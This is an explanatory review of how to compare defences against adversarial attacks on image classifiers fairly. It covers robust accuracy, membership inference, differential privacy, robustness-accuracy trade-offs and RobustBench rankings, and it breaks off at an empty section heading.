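# Evaluating defences against adversarial machine learning fairly: robustness, privacy and clean accuracy

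## What defences protect against and what is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Some attackers want a trained model to give wrong answers; others want to learn something about its training data. A defence changes the model, its training or the way it handles inputs to make one such attack harder. The change usually has drawbacks. The model may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs or become more vulnerable to a different attack, and papers that introduce defences often report only some of these effects. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe the field's results as "routinely incomparable", because papers use different assumptions and methods.

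Evaluating a defence involves three quantities: accuracy on ordinary inputs, accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered, and how much the model reveals about its training data. "Fair" here describes the comparison between defences, not a model's equal treatment of social groups, which researchers also call fairness.

A small image classifier serves as the example throughout. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and ships. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained a standard neural network on 25,000 of these photographs and kept another 25,000 out of training. For each photograph, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. It answered correctly on 92% of test images.

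### Four attacks on one classifier

An evasion attack happens after training. For example, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, until the classifier labels it "dog". The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Attackers outside the laboratory can use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

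In membership inference, the attacker has a photograph and wants to know whether it was among the 25,000 training images. The answer matters little for pictures of aeroplanes. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained on health records or MRI scans, where membership alone reveals something about a person's health.

Model inversion starts from the model and recovers recognisable content. If the network classified portraits by person, the attacker would search for an image that the network assigns to one person with high confidence, and the result could resemble that person's face. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such an image is similar in content to the training images but does not directly reproduce any of them. De Cristofaro accordingly classes model inversion as inference about a population and membership inference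 as inference about the training set. Because the two attacks expose different information, stopping one is only weak evidence that a defence will stop the other.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training images before or during training so that the finished model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, for instance, the model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a certain small pattern. Poisoning and model inversion matter less than evasion and membership inference for the comparisons that follow.

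### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its true class, with image and class drawn at random from the data that the model should handle. Clean accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on an unmodified image:

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

Robust accuracy needs a limit on what the attacker may do, since somebody who may change every pixel at will can simply replace the cat with a dog. The limit is the perturbation radius, r, and some measure of distance d says how far an altered image x′ lies from the original. A common choice for d is the largest change to any single pixel value. With r = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may then move each value up or down by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the average, over images, of the worst result the attacker can force on each one:

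robust accuracy at r = E[ min over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r of 1{ f(x′) = y } ]

The term 1{ f(x′) = y } equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image counts as a success only if the classifier gets every permitted version of it right. The unmodified image is one of the permitted versions, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. As r grows, robust accuracy can only fall or stay level. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea but replaces right and wrong with a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and takes the expected value of the largest loss within the radius.

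Clean accuracy is easy to estimate from a few thousand test images. The minimum in the second formula is harder to compute. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may take up to 17 values (from 8 below the original to 8 above), there are too many combinations to check. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

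Suppose a classifier labels 92 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack finds altered versions of 40 of those 92 that it mislabels. Measured robust accuracy is then 52%. The 40 failures are certain, because anyone can run the model on the altered images and check. The other 52 are uncertain, because the attack may have missed altered versions that would also fool the model. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 52%, and every attack, good or bad, gives an upper bound.

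The lowest figure is therefore the most informative. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares each attack's figure with the lowest that any competing attack reached. Evaluators get a still tighter bound by combining attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on 20 images and another fools it on 20 different ones, each alone gives 72%, but an attacker who uses both lowers the figure to 52%.

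*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as its true adversarial risk (its expected worst-case loss) minus the risk the attack demonstrates. Obscurity is never negative, so measured robustness can overestimate true robustness but not underestimate it, whereas ordinary test error can fall on either side of the true value. The size of the overestimate depends on both the defence and the attack.

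Measured robustness depends on the attack used, so a stronger attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. On CIFAR-10 with r = 8, Uesato and colleagues started from a robust accuracy of 75% for PixelDefend, which cleans up images before the model classifies them, and 47% for adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Under their stronger attack, PixelDefend fell below 10%, while for adversarial training they reported no figure below the original 47%. The High-level Guided Denoiser, a defence tested on the larger ImageNet collection, fell from 75% to zero.

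For certain networks, one can prove mathematically that no misleading version of a given image exists within the radius. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy for that set of images. When Carlini and colleagues (2019) surveyed the options, these guarantees covered only small perturbations, and the best defences without proofs had far higher estimated robustness. Most comparisons of defences therefore rely on attacks.

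Attacks often fail because of gradient masking. In a standard attack, the attacker computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker then moves all pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the radius if it has strayed outside, and repeats. A defence that makes the gradient vanish or fills it with noise gives the attacker no useful direction to follow, but the misleading images still exist. Uesato and colleagues found them by moving the image a finite distance in random directions and comparing the model's outputs to estimate the gradient.

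Carlini and colleagues (2019) use this as a diagnostic. An attacker who can see the gradients has more information than one who cannot, so an attack that uses them should nearly always do better. If it does worse, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Another check is to raise r until the model's accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If it never does, something is wrong with the attack.

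Model inversion also relies on gradient search, and the same failure can occur there. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) criticises evaluations that keep the attack and its settings fixed while new defences alter the gradients the attack follows. It warns that in such cases "we risk calling an optimization failure 'privacy'".

### Threat models and adaptive attacks

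These figures mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, one threat model might assume that the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows the network and all its parameters, and may change each pixel value by up to 8. An attack with such complete knowledge is white-box. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between grey-box, such as an attack by someone who knows the network's design but not its parameters.

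Carlini and colleagues (2019) regard the threat model as part of the defence, since without one the claim that a model is robust is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The threat model also limits which attacks count against the defence. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure may be useful to the field, but it does not break the defence.

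Evaluators should assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. The designer of an adaptive attack uses that knowledge to work out why existing attacks might fail against the defence, then changes the loss, the search procedure or the settings to get around the obstacle. Running a well-known attack with its default settings is not an adaptive attack, however strong it was against earlier models, because its inventors tuned it on those models. Designing adaptive attacks makes evaluation laborious and requires judgement that no benchmark quite removes, so two competent people may design attacks of different strength against the same defence.

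### Measuring what a model leaks

Membership inference can be defined formally as a game. A referee trains the model, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a training image or a fresh one. The attacker has to say which it was. Most attacks compute a score for the image and answer "member" if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on the image, because training lowers the loss specifically on the images the model has seen.

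For years researchers measured attacks by the share of answers they got right, and Carlini and colleagues (2021) showed why this is misleading. An attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest is right 50.05% of the time overall. An attack with a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user gets the same score. The first is a serious threat to the users it identifies, while the second is useless in practice.

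On their CIFAR-10 network, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time overall. But it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable at identifying members. Its success came from images with high loss, and the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the FPR is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly identifies as members. With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false accusations. If there are also 25,000 members, an attacker who guesses at random would find about 25 of them, while an attacker with a TPR of 5% would find 1,250 and could be confident about nearly all of them. At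 this FPR, the loss attack that had looked worrying found no members.

The same authors' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) compares two explanations for the target model's score on an image, that the model was trained on the image and that it was not. The attacker trains stand-in networks, some with the image and some without, and records how each group scores on it. The ratio of the two likelihoods then shows which group the target model's score more closely resembles. This calibrates the attack to each image, which matters because a low loss on an easy image is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. At low FPRs, LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, a 2026 re-examination, reports that it is still widely regarded as the best attack of its kind when FPRs must be extremely low and the attacker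 sees only the model's outputs.

A model leaks at least as much as an attack extracts, and a better attack might extract more. The measured true positive rate (TPR) is therefore a lower bound on leakage, whereas measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on robustness. In both cases, a weak attack makes the defence look better than it is.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) object that the TPR over a whole dataset is still an average. A person whose record leaks is not helped by the other 24,999 records being safe. The paper proposes measuring leakage for the most exposed records. To do this efficiently, the evaluator adds records called canaries to the training data to stand in for the most exposed ones.

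### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy approaches leakage from above. It is a property of the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. Let A be the procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. In the form that De Cristofaro gives, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

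Pr[ A(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a given photograph was in the training set. With ε = 0.1, nothing the attacker learns from the trained model can raise their confidence in either answer above 52.5%. With ε = 1 the ceiling is about 73%, and with ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is almost no limit.

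The inequality also limits the ratio of TPR to FPR, since "the attacker says member" is one of the outcomes it covers. At ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can be at most about 0.27%. Aerni and colleagues stress that the limit holds for every dataset and record, with the probabilities taken over the randomness of training and of the attack. This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit that holds only on average over a population.

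The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise. The noise reduces accuracy, so practitioners often accept large values of ε. The 2020 US Census release, a set of statistics rather than a neural network, used ε = 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues; e^19.61 is more than 300 million. Such a large ε does not prove that the data are exposed, because the mathematical analysis often assumes the worst case and can overstate the leakage. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also auditing the trained model by attacking it, often with canaries, and measuring how much it leaks. The true leakage lies between what the attack demonstrates and what the guarantee permits, and that range can be wide.

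The guarantee applies to individual records. It does not hide patterns that many records share, which a classifier is supposed to learn, and it does not protect the model's parameters from theft.

### Comparing defences with more than one cost

Nearly every defence has a setting that its user can adjust, such as the perturbation radius in adversarial training or the amount of noise in DP-SGD. Each value of the setting gives a particular mix of accuracy, robustness and privacy, called an operating point. A single published result describes only one point on the curve of operating points that the defence can reach.

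Defences can be compared on a chart with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical axis. In an invented example, defence P has 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy, defence Q has 80% and 45%, and defence R has 92% and 20%. P dominates Q because it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Neither P nor R dominates the other, because R makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images but P withstands more attacks. The points that no other point dominates, here P and R, form the Pareto frontier. Vassilev and colleagues ask researchers to plot new defences this way, and they accept that a method that gains on one axis and loses on the other does not count as an improvement.

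Each height on the chart is an upper bound, and a better attack lowers the points by different amounts, as it did with PixelDefend. A defence that dominates another on measured values can therefore lose that dominance when a better attack is found. Dominance can also depend on which axes the chart has. If Q turned out to leak much less training data than P, a third axis for leakage would put Q back on the frontier. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 defences in *Landseer*, a framework for testing defences in combination, and observe that each typically addresses one risk in isolation.

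There is evidence that such conflicts are common enough to matter. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested defences against model inversion on evasion attacks, which their designers had not set out to prevent. It measured robust accuracy as the worst result across the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite. For all three general-purpose defences tested, less leakage was associated with lower robust accuracy. Some later defences had looked like exceptions, but *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* found that they fitted the pattern considerably better once the inversion attack was adapted to each. Both results are associations across a limited set of models, and whether a defence could avoid the conflict is still unknown.

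As a working definition, then, a comparison between defences is fair if it meets these conditions:

- The threat model is the same for each defence.
- Each defence faces an equally serious attack.
- The defenders have the same training data and comparable computing power.
- The operating points match, so that, for example, two defences have the same clean accuracy when the evaluator compares their leakage.
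- The evaluator reports all relevant costs, including those that the defence's designers did not set out to reduce.

The condition about attacks is the hardest to satisfy. "Equally serious" means that comparable effort and skill go into adapting the attack to each defence. Running identical code against two defences is not enough, because the code may fail against one of them for reasons that a determined attacker would quickly overcome. The condition about operating points prevents a less obvious error, which Aerni and colleagues found in evaluations of privacy defences. Researchers compared their own method with a version of DP-SGD that had much lower accuracy, so readers could not tell from the accuracy or privacy figures which method was better.

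Even a comparison that meets every condition may leave two defences on the frontier, one more robust and the other more private or more accurate. Carlini and colleagues (2019) note that when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. For a system under constant attack, the same loss could be well worth accepting. If accuracy, robustness and privacy conflict, is there still a right way to judge one defence better than another?

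## Why robust image classifiers lose accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training kept its 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when a stronger attack brought PixelDefend below 10%, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) list an adversarially trained network with 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.3% for an ordinary network of the same design, so the robust network misclassifies nearly three times as many unattacked images.

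### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a program feeds the network a small batch of images, computes the loss, adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower it, and goes on to the next batch. Adversarial training puts an attack before each adjustment:

1. Take a batch of training photographs with their labels.
2. Shift the pixel values of each photograph by small random amounts.
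3. Run several steps of the standard gradient attack on each photograph, raising the loss while keeping every pixel value within r of the original.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, which keep their original labels.
5. Go on to the next batch and attack the network again, since its weights have changed.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe typical settings for CIFAR-10: ten attack steps of 2 each, on the scale from 0 to 255, with r = 8. Write θ for the weights and L for the loss. The procedure then tries to solve

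min over θ of E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r of L(f(x′), y) ]

The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training searches for the outer minimum. Ten attack steps only approximate the maximum, for the same reason that an evaluator's attack may miss misleading images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with this attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

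### One method, many operating points

Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that a model can fail under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the photograph before anyone touches it, or it may classify the photograph correctly while a change within r is enough to push it across the boundary into another class. They call the share of images in the latter group the boundary error, so that

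robust error = clean error + boundary error

For the adversarially trained network above, clean error is 12.7% and boundary error about 40%, which leaves the 47% robust accuracy. Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second measures how much the network's output changes when the image is altered, and does not involve the label y. The attack inside TRADES therefore looks for the alteration that changes the output most, whether or not the network classified the original image correctly.

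The weight β sets the balance. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.) With β near zero, the method is almost ordinary training. As β grows, the network gains more from giving the same output throughout the neighbourhood of each photograph, and less from giving the right one. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β, with r just under 8. Five of them show the pattern:

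| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

None of the ten points on the curve is better than another on both clean and robust accuracy, but the trade-off between the two varies a great deal. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a percentage point over the whole range of β.

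The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy complicates comparisons between methods. On a larger network, Zhang and colleagues report 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES at β = 6, compared with 47.0% for an earlier adversarially trained network under the same 20-step attack. But TRADES has 84.9% clean accuracy at that setting, 2.4 points below the earlier network, so part of the gain comes from choosing a different balance. At β = 1, TRADES is better on both measures, with 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, but its gain in robust accuracy is 2.1 points rather than 9.6. The β = 6 result alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

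### A task where the loss is unavoidable

A curve like this describes one training method, and a better method might have a better curve. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which every classifier faces the trade-off. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Because η is small, each weak feature has the same sign as y only slightly more than half the time.

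With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean lies three standard deviations from zero and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. This is more accurate than the strong feature, at 95%, so training for clean accuracy alone favours the weak features.

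An attacker who can change every feature by up to r = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A shift of 0.06 is too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The theorem covers every classifier, including all mixtures of the two strategies. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − q, then

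robust accuracy ≤ q · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy.

The multiplier arises because some attacked inputs look the same as ordinary inputs with the opposite label. Suppose the strong feature is +1 while the weak features point to −1. In ordinary data, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of inputs with that label. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, as it is for 95%. The classifier must give the same answer in both cases. If it answers +1, it is right in the common attacked case and wrong in the rare ordinary one. Each point of clean error accepted this way adds 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy, and no better ratio is possible. More training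 data would not help, because the trade-off remains even when all the probabilities are known exactly.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in real data by training linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to features that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust classifier ignored every feature whose correlation fell below a threshold. When they trained ordinary classifiers on more and more features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. These results make the mechanism plausible for real images, but they do not establish that a deep network cannot avoid it.

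Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example, a line divided into stripes of width r that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no mistakes on ordinary points, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. In both constructions, the attacker can make members of one class look like typical members of the other. Whether this is also true of photographs depends on the distances between images of different classes, which are measurable.

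### Are the classes really that close?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute the premise that images from different classes are close enough for an attacker to turn one into the other. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. The closest pair was 54 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 56. An attacker with r = 8 can change each pixel by at most 8, a fraction of either distance. They found similar separation on three other datasets, after excluding a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

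If every possible image is more than 2r away from every possible image of another class, a classifier can achieve perfect clean and robust accuracy by assigning each image to the class with the nearest possible member. An attacker who changes a cat picture by at most r leaves it within r of the original and more than r from every possible picture of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". For r = 8, a separation just over 16 is enough.

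The task that Tsipras and colleagues built lacks this property. Its normal distributions have no outer limit, so the classes overlap. The bound also applies only if the attacker can move each weak feature by at least the distance between the two class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. They concede that they measured finite collections of images, so very similar images of different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set.

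A harder problem is that the ideal classifier has to know every possible cat, whereas a network learns from a limited number of examples. Yang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this is where much of the loss arises. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images and about 93% robust accuracy on them, so on those images it was accurate and robust at once. On test images the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinary network fell only from 100% to 93.8% in clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise. (A large gap between training and test images also concerns privacy, since membership inference exploits such differences.)

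If poor generalisation causes the loss, techniques that improve it should recover some of the accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and robust accuracy fell slightly with standard adversarial training. The attack in these tests had only ten steps, so the robust accuracy figures may be too high for all the networks. But the SVHN result shows that at least one published combination of clean and robust accuracy was some way below what the same network and data allowed.

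### How correct extra examples can mislead

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, dispute a different premise, that the loss would remain even with unlimited data. They point out that researchers choose perturbations too small to change what a person sees. People can therefore classify the images both accurately and robustly, and a flexible network with enough data should be able to do the same. The question is then why adversarial training lowers accuracy when data are limited, even though every altered image has the correct label.

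A very small model illustrates their explanation. In it, the true outcome is 1·a + 0·b, and the training data so far contain no information about either coefficient. A learner that prefers small coefficients will guess 0 for both. Add one correct example, with a = 1, b = 1 and outcome 1, and the smallest coefficients that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The guess for a has improved, but the guess for b, which was right, is now wrong. If the variance of b in ordinary data is more than three times that of a, the average squared error goes up. The correct example makes predictions worse because the learner attributes half of the outcome to b. Further examples that separate the effects of a and b would correct the error.

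On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seemingly found the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as they added more. The two results may come from different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) in which the gap first widens and then closes with more data if the attack is weak, but never closes if the attack is strong enough to change the true answer.

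Labelled photographs are costly, but unlabelled ones are plentiful. In robust self-training, one first trains an ordinary network, uses it to label a large pool of extra images, and then trains a robust network on everything. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression this removes the trade-off completely. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already reported that it mostly did so in a toy problem. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to CIFAR-10, the results for deep networks were:

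| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Both accuracies of the robust network rose with the extra images. The ordinary network improved with them too. When both networks are trained on the same data, the gap between them falls from 7.9 points to 4.6, so the extra data removed somewhat less than half of the loss. Comparing the robust network's 91.8% with the 95.2% that ordinary training reached without the extra images gives a gap of only 3.4 points, which understates the loss.

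The loss of clean accuracy also depends on which changes the attacker may make to an image. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to resist small rotations and shifts of the whole picture, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while robust accuracy against those changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robustness therefore need not reduce clean accuracy, and the losses reported in the literature mostly concern robustness to small changes to individual pixels.

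These arguments can be reconciled. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for some distributions, and nothing in the later work contradicts the proof. Yang and colleagues give good reason to think that the standard photograph collections are not among those distributions. We can't tell from either result how accurate a robust network trained by today's methods will be, so we have to look at the networks people have trained.

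### How much accuracy published models give up

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy known for each, in most cases the result of the AutoAttack suite. For each model, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of the robust one. The result depends on which ordinary model one picks, so he used several:

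- the best, the median and the median of the top ten on Papers with Code, a site that collects published benchmark results
- the best model published up to the year in which the robust model appeared
- an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one, or a related architecture if nobody had published a figure for the same one.

The table gives robust models' average accuracy gap, in percentage points, to the best ordinary model and to ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture. The number of models with an exact architecture match is in brackets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

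| Images and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, small total change | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, 4 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 (30) |

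The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model matters to an organisation free to deploy any model. It is a weaker measure of the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also differ in architecture and often in training data. Bunzel tried to control for data by excluding models that Papers with Code marks as using extra images, but the best figure stayed the same on all four tests, so the filter does not remove the problem.

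The last column comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost to robustness itself. When Bunzel includes related architectures, the gap for CIFAR-100 is 17.5 points, but that figure looks unreliable. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, it implies that the ordinary counterpart has an accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the number he uses for a CIFAR-10 network and far above the 80.75% he gives for a comparable ordinary network on CIFAR-100. Even when only exact matches are counted, the loss is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 under the same attack limit, though ten models are too few to estimate reliably how much larger.

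Bunzel trained no networks himself and took all the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, which adds an uncertainty of a percentage point or more. For the common WideResNet-28-10 architecture, he uses a clean accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary network of that architecture on RobustBench has 94.8%, presumably because the teams trained their networks differently.

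The gap in accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed, but unevenly. On CIFAR-10, the average robust model was 14.9 points behind the best ordinary model of the day in 2020 and 8.1 points behind in 2024. On ImageNet, the gap fell from 30.0 to 13.7 points over the same period. The CIFAR-10 gap was only 6.4 points in 2018, but RobustBench lists just one robust model from that year, and ordinary models improved sharply in 2019. Since then, the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 has stayed close to 99.5%, which leaves little room for further gains to widen the gap.

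A leaderboard of robust models shows little of this loss. If one robust model has 93% clean accuracy and another 88%, a reader may think 93% is good without knowing what an undefended model would achieve. As Bunzel notes, a company might accept a loss of 2 points for protection against attacks but find a loss of 10 points unacceptable. RobustBench does list one ordinary network, in the last row of its CIFAR-10 table, but comparing robust models with it alone can be misleading. The top-ranked model has 93.7% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points less than the ordinary network's 94.8%, but it is much larger and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. Compared with the best ordinary model, it loses 5.8 points. The fairest reference would be an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same synthetic images, and neither RobustBench nor *VanillaBench* includes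 one.

### Whether data and computing power close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top-ranked model in a study of how far scale alone could improve adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. From the results, they fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size and the amount and quality of the data, then used the formulas to choose settings for larger runs.

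Scale clearly improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the 2019 TRADES network, trained with a weight of β = 6, at 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also used the TRADES loss, with β = 5, and their best network reached 93.7% and 73.7%. The two weights are too close to explain the gains, which came from a bigger network, far more data and various refinements in training.

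They forecast that robust accuracy will rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%. Matching their estimate of human robust accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited data, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. Such a long extrapolation deserves caution, and the formulas describe one family of networks on one collection of small images. The formulas also give little indication of how much clean accuracy robust training loses. Every run used the same β, so the study does not measure the trade-off at each scale, and it includes no ordinary networks trained on the same synthetic images.

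To find out why the forecast levels off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the images. They judged 727 to be invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be about 90%. This figure does not estimate how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them, because this attack targeted the network.

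Three members of the research team judged the images, so the exact share of invalid ones is uncertain. But the result weakens the argument that human performance proves a perfectly robust and accurate classifier is possible, at least for r = 8 on images this small. It does not refute Yang and colleagues, who measured distances between real photographs rather than attacked images. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy could still exist, but it would have to label some attacked images "horse" when people see something else.

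The same difficulty may explain part of the lost accuracy on ordinary images. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can create invalid images too. Adversarial training then rewards the network for labelling a picture that looks like a deer as a "horse", which could plausibly make it worse at recognising real deer. To the extent that this happens, some of the lost accuracy comes from choosing too large a radius for such small photographs.

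## RobustBench and the ranking of robust image classifiers

To find the best robust image classifier, researchers usually consult RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Bunzel took his 186 models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced it, reports more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and notes that it is often unclear which of their defences work. Much of that doubt arose because many published defences failed when they were retested.

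### How published defences failed, 2018 to 2020

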